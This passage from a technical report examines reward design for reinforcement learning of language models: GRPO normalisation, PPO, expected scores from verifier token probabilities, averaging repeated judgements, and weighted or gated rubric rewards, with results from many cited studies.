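The change helped on all three, although the uncertainty ranges for creative writing overlap slightly. When Li, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with rewards that also favoured variety, one version improved on creative writing by 6.6 points and the other lost 0.9. In maths, where the reward was an exact pass or fail, the division made little difference. They conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. The tasks are relevant to this report, but the reward came from a scalar reward model, which gives the same response the same score every time. Its errors therefore differ from the random variation of a verifier that writes a new critique for each judgement.

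*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict what share of people would choose each gamble in a pair. The main reward was 1 minus the size of the error. With ordinary GRPO, the model suffered mode collapse. It gave the same response to every pair, working out both gambles' expected values and then predicting 50% for each. Other error formulas and bonuses for diverse predictions didn't prevent this, but removing the division from GRPO did. The final model predicted choices about as well as one trained directly on the human data.

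In that experiment, the gaps could be accurate and still matter too little to justify a large advantage. If 50% of people chose a gamble, seven predictions of 52% would each earn 0.98 and one prediction of 50% would earn 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would turn that difference of 0.02 into an advantage of +2.65 for the best prediction. The same could happen when a judge of short stories correctly detects small differences. However, Zhu and colleagues do not list a lower learning rate among their remedies, and leaving out the division makes the advantages at least ten times smaller in any group whose rewards lie within 0.2 of each other, so gentler training could explain some of the recovery.

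Collapse can also happen without the division. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with random numbers and trained without the division, the model again predicted 50% for everything, and its reasoning often became multilingual gibberish. Predicting 50% made sense because it gives the smallest average error when the targets are random. A policy trained on a verifier whose scores had little to do with the stories could likewise settle on whatever output was safest.

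Two studies on opinion and taste suggest that removing the division often changes little. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports no clear difference in groups of two. In groups of four, the error was 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it.

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music in answer to requests on Reddit. In one version, the reward for each recommended title was the share of people answering the request who had also named it, so a title named by one person in 40 earned 0.025. If only one of eight lists had such a title in a given position, the division gave it the same advantage as a title that all 40 had named. A run with this reward and a three-billion-parameter Llama model diverged, and after about 850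 steps its measured drift from the reference copy had risen from 0.6 to 47. A run with a different model and limits on list length trained normally, so the division may not have been the only cause.

They then compared division by the group's standard deviation with division by that of the whole batch. Division by batch preserves the relative sizes of score gaps, as Dr. GRPO does, but without the general drop in step size, so it is a cleaner test of the remedy. It did slightly worse. With a two-billion-parameter model, 22.5% of people's suggestions appeared in the top 20 with division by group and 22.0% with division by batch. For a related pass/fail reward, the small advantage of division by group disappeared in larger models. The result is compatible with Li, Zhang and colleagues' rule, since these rewards came from counting real suggestions and had no judging error. It also shows that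 division by group can be used on a task that is a matter of taste without visible harm.

The remedy failed most clearly in *Turn-PPO* (2025), where Li, Zhou and colleagues trained models to act over many turns, either buying products in a simulated online shop or solving a box-pushing puzzle. Several GRPO runs collapsed abruptly. The model that crashed most often was a small reasoning model in the shop. Leaving out the division didn't help it, nor did removing the penalty for drift, and using more prompts with fewer attempts at each only delayed the crash. Li, Zhou and colleagues blame the use of one advantage for every turn, together with the randomness of estimates based on a few attempts. The rewards came from the shop and the puzzle, so the experiment didn't test how a verifier's errors affect training. It is most relevant to long conversations, where a single score at the end would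 have to cover both good and bad turns.

### What would remain under PPO

PPO compares each score with a second network's prediction instead of the group average, and it keeps the size of a gap. If the network predicts that a story will score 7, a score of 7.01 gives an advantage of roughly +0.01 and a score of 8 gives roughly +1. Many implementations then rescale the advantages across the batch, which preserves their relative sizes. Unlike GRPO and its relatives, PPO therefore doesn't inflate tiny gaps within a group or let one misread score shrink the differences between seven others. Under PPO, the misread score would mainly affect its own story, while adding a small error to what the second network learns to predict.

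Errors in the scores would remain. An output that scored 8 by chance would still earn a full point more than one that scored 7, rounding would still turn 7.48 and 7.52 into 7 and 8, and a reward model that favoured dark images would still give them higher scores. PPO would only partly solve the problem of tied scores. If eight stories all scored 7 when the value network had predicted 6.5, PPO would make all eight more likely, but it could not learn which was best.

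Li, Zhou and colleagues found PPO more stable than GRPO in practice. PPO finished training in all three settings where GRPO crashed, and did about as well in the two where GRPO also finished. Those runs had no judge, so the case for PPO with a generative verifier as the reward rests on the formulas. PPO's second network would also have to learn what to expect from noisy scores. Even without that noise, its learning rate had to be five to ten times that of the policy, and slight changes to either rate could make training fail.

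## How can a verifier give finer scores?

When a verifier gives two stories the same score, neither PPO nor a change to GRPO's arithmetic can recover a difference between them. But a verifier that prints 7 for both may have given 6 a high probability for one story and 8 a high probability for the other. A developer can measure such differences without retraining the verifier, either by using the probabilities it assigns to each possible score or by averaging several judgements of each story.

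### The expected score

A printed score is a token like any other, so the verifier assigns a probability to each possible score before it prints one. Most judging programs take the likeliest score and ignore the rest. The expected score is the average of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, two stories with true qualities of 6.6 and 7.4 both scored 7. Suppose these were the probabilities behind those scores:

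| Story | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7 | 7.4 |

The second story's expected score is 6 × 0.45 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.05 = 6.6. If the other two stories had expected scores of 6.2 and 7.8, the four advantages would be −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26, the same as without rounding. This is a favourable example, because a real verifier's probabilities may not track quality this closely.

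*TrustJudge* (2025) explains that information is lost because many different distributions share the same most likely score, and taking only that score discards the rest of the distribution. The expected score keeps more of this information, but not all of it. If a verifier is certain that one story deserves a 7 but evenly split between 5 and 9 on another, both have an expected score of 7, although readers may either love or hate the second. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, combine the full distributions from several judges before calculating a score, to keep this information for longer.

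Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combine the expected score with repeated judgements in two steps:

$$e_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} P_{c,k}(g)\,n_g, \qquad R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k} e_{c,k}$$

Here $e_{c,k}$ is the expected score from the $k$-th judgement on criterion $c$. There are $G$ score tokens; $P_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability of token $g$, and $n_g$ is the number it stands for. The reward $R$ averages the expected scores over $K$ repeated judgements and $C$ criteria.

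They show the verifier two attempts at the same task and prompt it to score each on a 20-level scale. Each level is a letter, so that it takes up only one token. A score such as 7.25 would be spread over several tokens, whose probabilities are harder to combine. The verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returns the probabilities of at most 20 tokens at a time.

Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, by checking whether successful attempts scored higher than failed ones. When they used the most likely score, 26.7% of comparisons tied, but none tied when they used the expected score. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as $G$ rose from 1 to 20.

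In that experiment, $G$ is probably the number of token probabilities used in the calculation, so $G=1$ would mean using only the most likely token. It cannot be the number of levels on the scale, because a one-level scale would give every attempt the same score. The gain also seems to come from averages of 16 judgements, since the paper reports 77.5% accuracy for 16 repeats.

Over the same range, the signal-to-noise ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. This ratio is the average score gap between successful and failed attempts, divided by the gap's standard deviation. If the gaps were normally distributed, the change would raise accuracy only from 78.1% to 78.8%, so most of the 4.4-point gain probably comes from breaking ties. A comparison counts as accurate here when the successful attempt scores higher, so a tie seems to count as a failure, and even breaking ties at random would get half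 of them right.

### When ties become errors

In one example of what happens to the ties, two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One checked its new query against the original on the real database. The other used an altered copy for this check, and its solution failed the hidden test. Gemini identified the problem but described the difference mildly, in terms such as "slightly cleaner". Kwok and colleagues had it judge the pair 100 times. Here $G$ does mean the number of levels on the scale.

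| Score | Right order | Tied | Wrong order | Average advantage of the correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Expected, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | +0.38 |
| Expected, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | +0.54 |

The most likely score was never wrong, but it was rarely useful. The expected score over 20 levels was right in 65 more runs than the most likely score, but it was wrong in 23.

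The last column is a calculation, not a result from the paper. It assumes that GRPO trains on the two attempts as a group of two, so the higher-scoring attempt gets +1 and the other −1, or both get zero if they tie. On average, the 20-level expected score would push the policy towards the correct attempt more than four times as hard as the most likely score would, but its push would also vary more. Dividing the average push by its standard deviation gives 0.37 for the most likely score, 0.41 for the five-level expected score and 0.64 for the 20-level one. On this measure, the five-level expected score is hardly better than the most likely score on the same five levels, because it breaks so many ties in favour of the incorrect attempt.

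If the ties were discarded instead, the most likely score would always have pushed in the right direction in this example, but it would have taken about eight judgements to get each useful one.

This is a single pair that the paper chose as an illustration, and a hidden test had established which attempt was correct. Two equally good short stories will still get slightly different expected scores. Dynamic sampling won't remove a group of such stories, because their scores aren't tied, so a developer who switches to expected scores has more reason to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

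### More levels on the scale

A simpler idea is to ask the verifier for a score out of 100. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested something close to this on two sets of response pairs in which the preferred response is known. The table shows how often the two responses in a pair tied on RewardBench, the larger set.

| Judge and score | Ties, 9 levels | Ties, 99 levels |
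|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, likeliest | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, expected, rounded to a whole number | 16% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, likeliest | 35% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected, rounded to a whole number | 26% | 7% |

GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often when the scale had 11 times as many levels, presumably because it kept giving the same few scores. The ties also hid information about which response was better. On pairs that tied with nine levels, the unrounded expected score was higher for the preferred response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

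The longer scale brought no benefit when combined with the expected score. GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 88.0% to 86.7%, and Llama's stayed at 79.3%. Across all the comparisons, which covered four judges and several formats, the expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. Liu, James and colleagues also found that the expected score usually does better, but that the best range for the scale varies by judge and dataset, so a developer would have to test the range for each verifier.

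Using fewer levels can even work better when one level is mostly noise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a generative verifier that compares each response with a fixed reference response. Its middle category often disagreed with experts' preferences, so the developers converted the output to a two-level reward. They report clearer learning signals and faster convergence towards what experts prefer.

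### Does written reasoning narrow the scores?

Most generative verifiers write a critique before they give a score, and the critique changes the probability of each score. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked their judges for scores with and without a brief explanation first. On a nine-level scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.82 points without an explanation and 0.31 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48. When the distribution is narrower, using the expected score instead of the most likely one recovers less information.

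Explanations often lowered accuracy too. When judges scored responses and the program took the expected score, results were better without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without, while GPT-4o's hardly changed (87.4% and 88.0%). The exception was direct choice, where the judge only picks the better response, and small judges did worse without the explanation. On MT-Bench, the smaller set, leaving it out cut the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, from 75.4% to 33.4%.

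*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), by contrast, found that turning on the thinking mode of small Qwen3 models, which lets them reason at length before answering, raised their accuracy on RewardBench by 10.5 points. The two results may be compatible. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one prompt per format, asked for a short explanation, and used models without Qwen3's thinking mode. Reasoning can correct enough of a judge's mistakes to outweigh the loss of spread.

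A narrow distribution after a critique also does not mean that the verifier is reliable. Suppose that half of its critiques of a story praise the plot and lead to an 8, and the other half complain about the ending and lead to a 6. After any one critique the score looks certain, and the expected score is 8 or 6, never 7. In general, the variance of a printed score $s$ has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(s \mid \text{critique})\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{critique}]\big)$$

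A verifier's score varies partly because the verifier is still uncertain after writing its critique. Taking the expected score instead of sampling one removes this variation. The score also varies from one critique to the next, and only averaging over more critiques can reduce that. This is why Zhang and Hosseini's team averaged the scores from 32 critiques, even though their verifier already used the probability of "Yes" as its score.

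Critiques can also help a judge tell responses apart, even if they narrow the range of scores each one gets. In the medical run described earlier, far fewer groups tied when the judge wrote critiques.

Token probabilities are not available for some of the strongest models, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the reasoning, passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and calculated the score from Gemini's token probabilities. With one judgement per pair, this method was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores, and it eliminated the ties. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the combined method also benefits from a second model's opinion.

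### Averaging repeated judgements

Averaging needs no access to probabilities. It can also recover fractions of a point from whole-number scores, but only if the judgements vary. Take the story with a true quality of 7.4. A verifier with no noise would round this to 7 every time, and a thousand judgements would still average 7. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a point before rounding, the verifier gives the story these scores:

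| Score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The long-run average is 7.40. The noise pushes the story's score over the rounding boundary at 7.5 often enough for the average to recover the fraction lost in rounding. Engineers sometimes add noise to a signal before rounding it for the same reason, which is called dithering. Too little noise makes the average less accurate. With a standard deviation of a tenth of a point, the story would score 8 only 16% of the time and the average would be 7.16.

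If the $K$ judgements have independent errors, the average $\bar{s}$ behaves as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{s}] \approx q + b, \qquad \text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one score, and $q$ and $b$ are true quality and bias as before. In the example, a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.58. Four judgements reduce this to 0.29 and sixteen to 0.15, so halving the error costs four times as many judgements. The bias, such as an extra point for length, does not change at all. Judgements from the same model also tend to share errors, which makes the real improvement smaller than the formula suggests.

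In Kwok and colleagues' tests, averaging the most likely scores from 16 judgements reduced ties from 26.7% to 5.5%. Averaging expected scores also helped, raising accuracy from 74.7% with one judgement to 77.5% with 16. But a single expected score was about as accurate as the average of 16 most likely scores. When the score probabilities are available, calculating an expected score from them takes much less compute than repeating the judgement.

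In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to benefit from having its judgements sampled repeatedly and combined. For each request, their model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, writes principles for judging the responses, then a critique of each response, then a score from 1 to 10 for each. In the main stage of training, they rewarded the model when it gave the best response the highest score and penalised it otherwise. To use it, they sample $k$ judgements, shuffling the order of the responses each time, and add up each response's scores. A single judgement allows ten possible scores, while the total of eight judgements allows 73 and the total of 32 allows 289.

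They also trained a second, scalar model to recognise bad judgements, because some sets of principles are poor. It discards the worse half of the judgements before the votes are added. The table gives accuracy in picking the best response on four benchmarks, including results for a scalar reward model that they built from the same base model.

| Verifier | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
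|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes, worse half discarded | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues report that eight votes raise the overall score by 2.7 points, from 67.9 to 70.6, compared with a single randomly sampled judgement. The single judgement in the table instead takes the most likely token at every step, and it scores 69.9. Eight votes improve on that score by only 0.7 points, and 32 votes by 1.1. Much of the gain from voting therefore comes from undoing the harm of random sampling. Discarding bad judgements adds another 1.8 points to the 32-vote score, more than the 1.1 points gained by voting.

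Taking 32 votes raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human preferences, the kind of agreement that matters most for subjective tasks. All these figures measure how accurately the verifier picks the best response. Liu, Wang and colleagues left using their verifier as a training reward to future work.

### Finer scores in training

Kwok and colleagues did use their verifier in training, although on maths, when they trained Qwen3-8B on the MATH problems using GRPO with 16 responses per group. The baseline reward was based on the answer and its format. The other runs added the verifier's preference among the 16 responses to this reward, with a weight of 0.1. Averaged over three runs, training with the verifier reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps, which the paper reports as 1.1 times the sample efficiency. The step count doesn't include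 the verifier's computation.

The weight of 0.1 may not keep the verifier's influence small. When half of the answers are right, the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the verifier's contribution is about a fifth of that. When all 16 answers are wrong, the rewards differ only because of the verifier's preferences. If the run divided by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, that would cancel the 0.1 and give the preferences full strength. So the verifier has the most influence in groups where the answer key can't distinguish between the responses, which includes every group on a subjective task.

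*Crossing the Reward Bridge* gives the most direct comparison of coarse and fine rewards. Its verifier takes a question, a reference answer and the last step of a response, and outputs a verdict on whether the response's answer matches the reference, without writing any reasoning. The binary reward is 1 if the verdict is a match and 0 if it isn't. The soft reward is the probability the verifier assigns to a match, so an answer it rejects with 70% confidence still gets 0.3. The policy was a seven-billion-parameter model, tested on 6,000 college exam questions in subjects such as law, medicine and economics. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly after training.

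| Training algorithm | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft | 72B verifier, binary | 72B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3 | 31.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1 | 29.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 |

The soft reward helped with two of the three algorithms. In maths, the soft and binary rewards gave nearly the same results, probably because the verifier gave near-certain judgements of whether two answers matched. The paper's larger experiments, with up to 100,000 training examples, used the binary reward.

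The same paper also tested a soft reward that used no language model and measured how many words the response shared with the reference answer. This score was very fine, but it did worse than a simple binary rule in all six comparisons. With REINFORCE, it reached only 41.7% in maths, against 57.2% for the rule. Correct answers in different words scored badly, so the extra levels mostly reflected wording rather than correctness.

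These experiments don't show that soft rewards work for stories, which have no reference answer to match. The 2026 conference version justifies the method on the grounds that language models and human evaluators agree closely when a correct reference answer is available. *RLPR* (2025) takes its reward from token probabilities instead of a separate verifier, but it also needs reference answers.

### What text adds to a number

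If the only aim is to have more score levels, generating text is an inefficient way to get them. A scalar reward model already gives continuous scores that rarely tie, and it uses far less compute because it doesn't write a critique.

Small scoring models can also work as rewards. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) used GRPO to train two small Qwen models to write open-ended answers, and compared four rewards. Two measured similarity to a reference response. The other two were PrefBERT, a lightweight scorer, and GRM-llama-3B, a much larger reward model (unrelated to DeepSeek-GRM). PrefBERT did about as well as the larger model, and both clearly beat the similarity measures. The small models trained with PrefBERT matched or exceeded a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not had this training. A language model judged the results. None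 of the four rewards wrote a critique, so the experiment doesn't show how a generative verifier would have compared.

The scalar model in Liu, Wang and colleagues' table strengthens the objection. It scored 68.3 on PPE Preference, higher than DeepSeek-GRM even with 32 votes and the worse half of them discarded. The ranking reverses on RMB, where the scalar model scored 57.9 and a single judgement from DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0.

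Text mainly helps by allowing the judgement to be corrected or redirected. A scalar model repeats its error however often a developer runs it, whereas two critiques can contain different mistakes that partly cancel. This works only if the critique affects the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested a hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a number through an extra layer. Eight samples improved it by only 0.3 points, because the number hardly changed when the critique did. A second model can also check the text, which let them discard bad judgements.

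The other advantage is that a developer can change a generative verifier's standard by changing its instructions. A magazine editor who wants quieter endings can write that in the prompt, whereas a scalar model would need new preference data. Good instructions can also make verdicts more accurate. When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B principles that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy on a difficult set of chat responses rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. GPT-4o improved less, from 76.1% to 77.8%, and unfiltered principles that it wrote itself didn't help (75.9%). Filtering the principles required knowing which response was better, so for short stories someone has to decide which principles are right.

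## Does judging by separate criteria make a better reward?

A rubric sets out such principles as a list of criteria, so the verifier answers several narrow questions about a response instead of one broad one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a medical example. A patient has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria:

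- Two are essential: the answer must use the right formula and must recommend about 150 milliequivalents.
- Three are important: it should explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, show the calculation, and use the patient's own data.
- One is optional: it may interpret the patient's base deficit.
- One covers a pitfall: it should mention the danger of correcting too fast.

A program can turn the verdicts into a reward with a weighted sum:

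$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The weights in the example add to 5.3, so a response that misses only the optional criterion gets 5.0/5.3, or 0.94.

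Alternatively, the verifier can be shown the whole rubric and give the response one overall score from 1 to 10. This leaves the weighting of the criteria to the verifier. The reward has at most ten levels, and the verifier could give most responses an 8.

### One score with the rubric in view

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged 16 sampled responses per prompt. Stronger models had used a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt, and the rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

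The overall score with the rubric in view gave the best results, ahead of the weighted sum. Its relative gains over a 1–10 score without any guidance were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain may be the better guide to general ability, because HealthBench grades answers against physicians' rubrics, which probably favours a policy trained on rubrics. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

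A smaller experiment separates the possible reasons for the gain. It used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, and the judge always gave a single score from 1 to 10.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
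| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |

A gap of 0.3 points is too small to support the claim by Gunjal and colleagues that even the weakest rubric significantly beats the reference answer. The gain over a judge with no guidance is clearer. It does not seem to depend on a stronger model passing its knowledge to the judge, because rubrics written by a seven-billion-parameter model without a reference answer still led to a score of 31.9%. Perhaps a rubric helps mainly by holding the judge to the same standard for all 16 responses.

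The range of criteria mattered more than their exact weights. Using only the essential criteria reduced the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing only the importance labels raised it to 38.8%.

In these experiments, the rubric helped most as instructions for a single judgement. None of this evidence shows that separate verdicts make a better reward than one score.

### How many levels a rubric really has

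Separate verdicts should at least give a finer reward. Suppose a rubric for short stories has five yes-or-no criteria. Two are essential (a character wants something, and the ending follows from earlier events), one is important (the characters sound different from each other), one is optional (the story has a title), and one covers a pitfall (the story avoids stock phrases). If all five have equal weight, the total can take six values. With the weights above, the 32 possible combinations of verdicts give 20 different totals.

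A group of stories from the same policy will probably use far fewer:

| Verdicts that vary within the group | Possible totals |
|---|---|
| All five, independently | 20 |
| Only ending, voices and stock phrases, because every story passes the other two | 8 |
| The same three, but voices and stock phrases always pass or fail together | 4 |
| The same three, and all of them always pass or fail together | 2 |

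A criterion that every story passes raises every total equally, so it doesn't affect how they compare. Criteria that always agree act as one criterion with a larger weight. They may agree because good stories tend to be good in several ways, or because a verifier that rates a story highly overall passes it on every criterion.

Judging by separate criteria can greatly reduce ties. If stories meet each of five equally weighted criteria nine times in ten, and the verdicts are independent, all the stories in a group of eight get the same score about 1.5% of the time. If the five verdicts on each story always agree, 43% of groups tie, as with a single pass/fail reward.

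Correlation also limits how much separate criteria reduce noise. Suppose each verdict has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in the average of $K$ verdicts is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big)$$

Averaging scores on five criteria cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single score's if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three-fifths, and no number of criteria can bring it below half.

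### Partial credit for images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, calculate what a reward loses if an image gets credit only for meeting every requirement in its prompt. They split the prompt into $K$ sub-questions, such as whether the cup is red, and write $q_k$ for the probability that an image satisfies exactly $k$ of them. Among pairs of images that satisfy different numbers of sub-questions, the all-or-nothing reward puts this share in the right order:

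$$\frac{2q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

An all-or-nothing reward, given only when a response meets every requirement, can rank two responses only if exactly one of them meets every requirement. Suppose a prompt has five independent requirements, and consider the pairs in which one response meets more of them than the other. If the generator meets each requirement half the time, the all-or-nothing reward ranks 8% of these pairs and ties the rest. If the generator meets each requirement nine times in ten, the reward ranks 90% of them. Partial credit therefore matters most while the generator is still weak. A reward equal to the proportion of satisfied sub-questions ranks all of these pairs correctly, provided that the sub-questions cover the whole prompt and the verifier answers them without error.

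An experiment by Liu, Zhang and colleagues supports the calculation. They trained two image generators, each with a different reward, and tested them on GenEval, which checks whether images have the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Pass/fail verifier | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| UnifiedReward, a continuous score | 0.73 | 0.74 |
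| Proportion of sub-questions satisfied | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The verifier that answered sub-questions was only slightly more accurate than the pass/fail one on a separate test of visual judgement (68.4% against 67.2%), so partial credit probably explains most of the difference in training. But GenEval measures how well an image follows its prompt, so an ugly image could still get full marks.

### Which criteria are worth having?

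*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) chooses criteria by trying them on example responses from a strong model (GPT-5.1) and a weak one (Llama-3.1-8B). A criterion's "edge" is the strong model's pass rate minus the weak model's. The edge is 0.6 if the strong model passes 90% of the time and the weak one 30%, and zero if both always pass.

Their program drafts five rubrics, keeps the one with the highest average edge, and then fills its gaps in four steps. First, it adds missing criteria from the four rejected drafts. Second, it checks whether the rubric covers each requirement in the prompt. Third, a model writes deliberately bad answers whose faults the rubric might miss, and a reviewer who sees only the task and the answer lists the faults. Fourth, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer lists what is still missing. The program adds criteria for any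 relevant requirements, faults and omissions that the rubric does not cover. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

Tkachenko and colleagues used each rubric to rank eight models' responses, then measured how well that ranking correlated with the one from an expert's rubric, averaged over four benchmarks. The first drafts had about 21 criteria and a correlation of 0.359. Adding criteria, for a total of 31, raised the correlation to 0.395, with most of the gain coming from the deliberately bad answers. Pruning the rubrics to about 27 criteria raised it again, to 0.408. A second round of additions and pruning reached 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method, RRD.

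Rubricon's rubrics also made a better reward. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with each method's rubrics. Training with Rubricon's led to a final score about 4.5% higher on 500 other prompts.

Agreement with human preferences improved much less. Excluding pairs with nearly equal scores, the program correctly predicted which of two responses people preferred 59.8% of the time. An AI agent that wrote rubrics in its own way was right 59.3% of the time. Both figures had standard errors of about 1.9 points. Tkachenko and colleagues point out that the benchmark contains deliberately difficult pairs.

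The edge is also risky to rely on for fiction, because using it assumes that the stronger model usually writes the better response. If the stronger model's stories were more polished but more predictable, a criterion that penalised predictable plots could have a negative edge, and the program would delete it.

### Adding criteria during training

The usefulness of a criterion can also change as the policy learns. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write stories using one criterion at a time. Over 200 steps, performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then fell.

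Their method therefore starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as judge. It compares the stories in pairs on each criterion instead of scoring each story, and a story's reward comes from the share of comparisons it wins.

The table shows the effect of the two changes. FictionBench measures how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's.

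| Reward | FictionBench win rate (%) | HealthBench improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, whole rubric from the start | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Comparisons, whole rubric from the start | 69.6 | – |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9 | 14.6 |

For stories, adding criteria gradually did not help on its own, and most of the gain came from comparisons. For medical answers, most of the gain came from the gradual schedule. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects, but scores less reliably whether a plot is clear. In a separate test, three professional annotators preferred the fully trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

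The order of the criteria may matter a good deal. On another writing test, Creative Writing v3, the model trained using comparisons with the whole rubric beat the original model 68.2% of the time. The gradual method's win rate was 69.3% in its main run, but 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1% in three runs with random orders. On FictionBench, all three random orders did at least as well as the main run, so a random order looks risky on only one of the two tests.

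The medical runs used the same 13 general criteria for every question, yet adding them gradually did about as well as using rubrics written for each question (13.4% against 13.5%). Gunjal and colleagues' fixed list did poorly, but it had only four criteria, while Motwani and colleagues based theirs on HealthBench's own grading rubrics, so it was much closer to the test.

### When one strength pays for another failure

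A weighted sum can reward the wrong response even if every verdict is correct. Suppose one answer to the bicarbonate question meets every criterion except stating the dose. It scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A shorter answer gives the formula, the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning about speed, but skips the other three criteria. It scores 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. Training would favour the first answer, even though it omits the dose the question asked for.

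*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a gate. If a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them, its reward is zero, as it would be for the answer without a dose. Other criteria count only for responses that pass the gate.

The gate has two drawbacks. If every response in a group fails an essential criterion, they all tie at zero, however close some came. A single wrong verdict can also reduce a good response's reward to zero. To make such errors less common, Yu and colleagues use a program wherever a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number. A language model copies the value out of the response without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. In an audit, this lowered undeserved credit for responses with no final answer from 15.1% to 11.5%.

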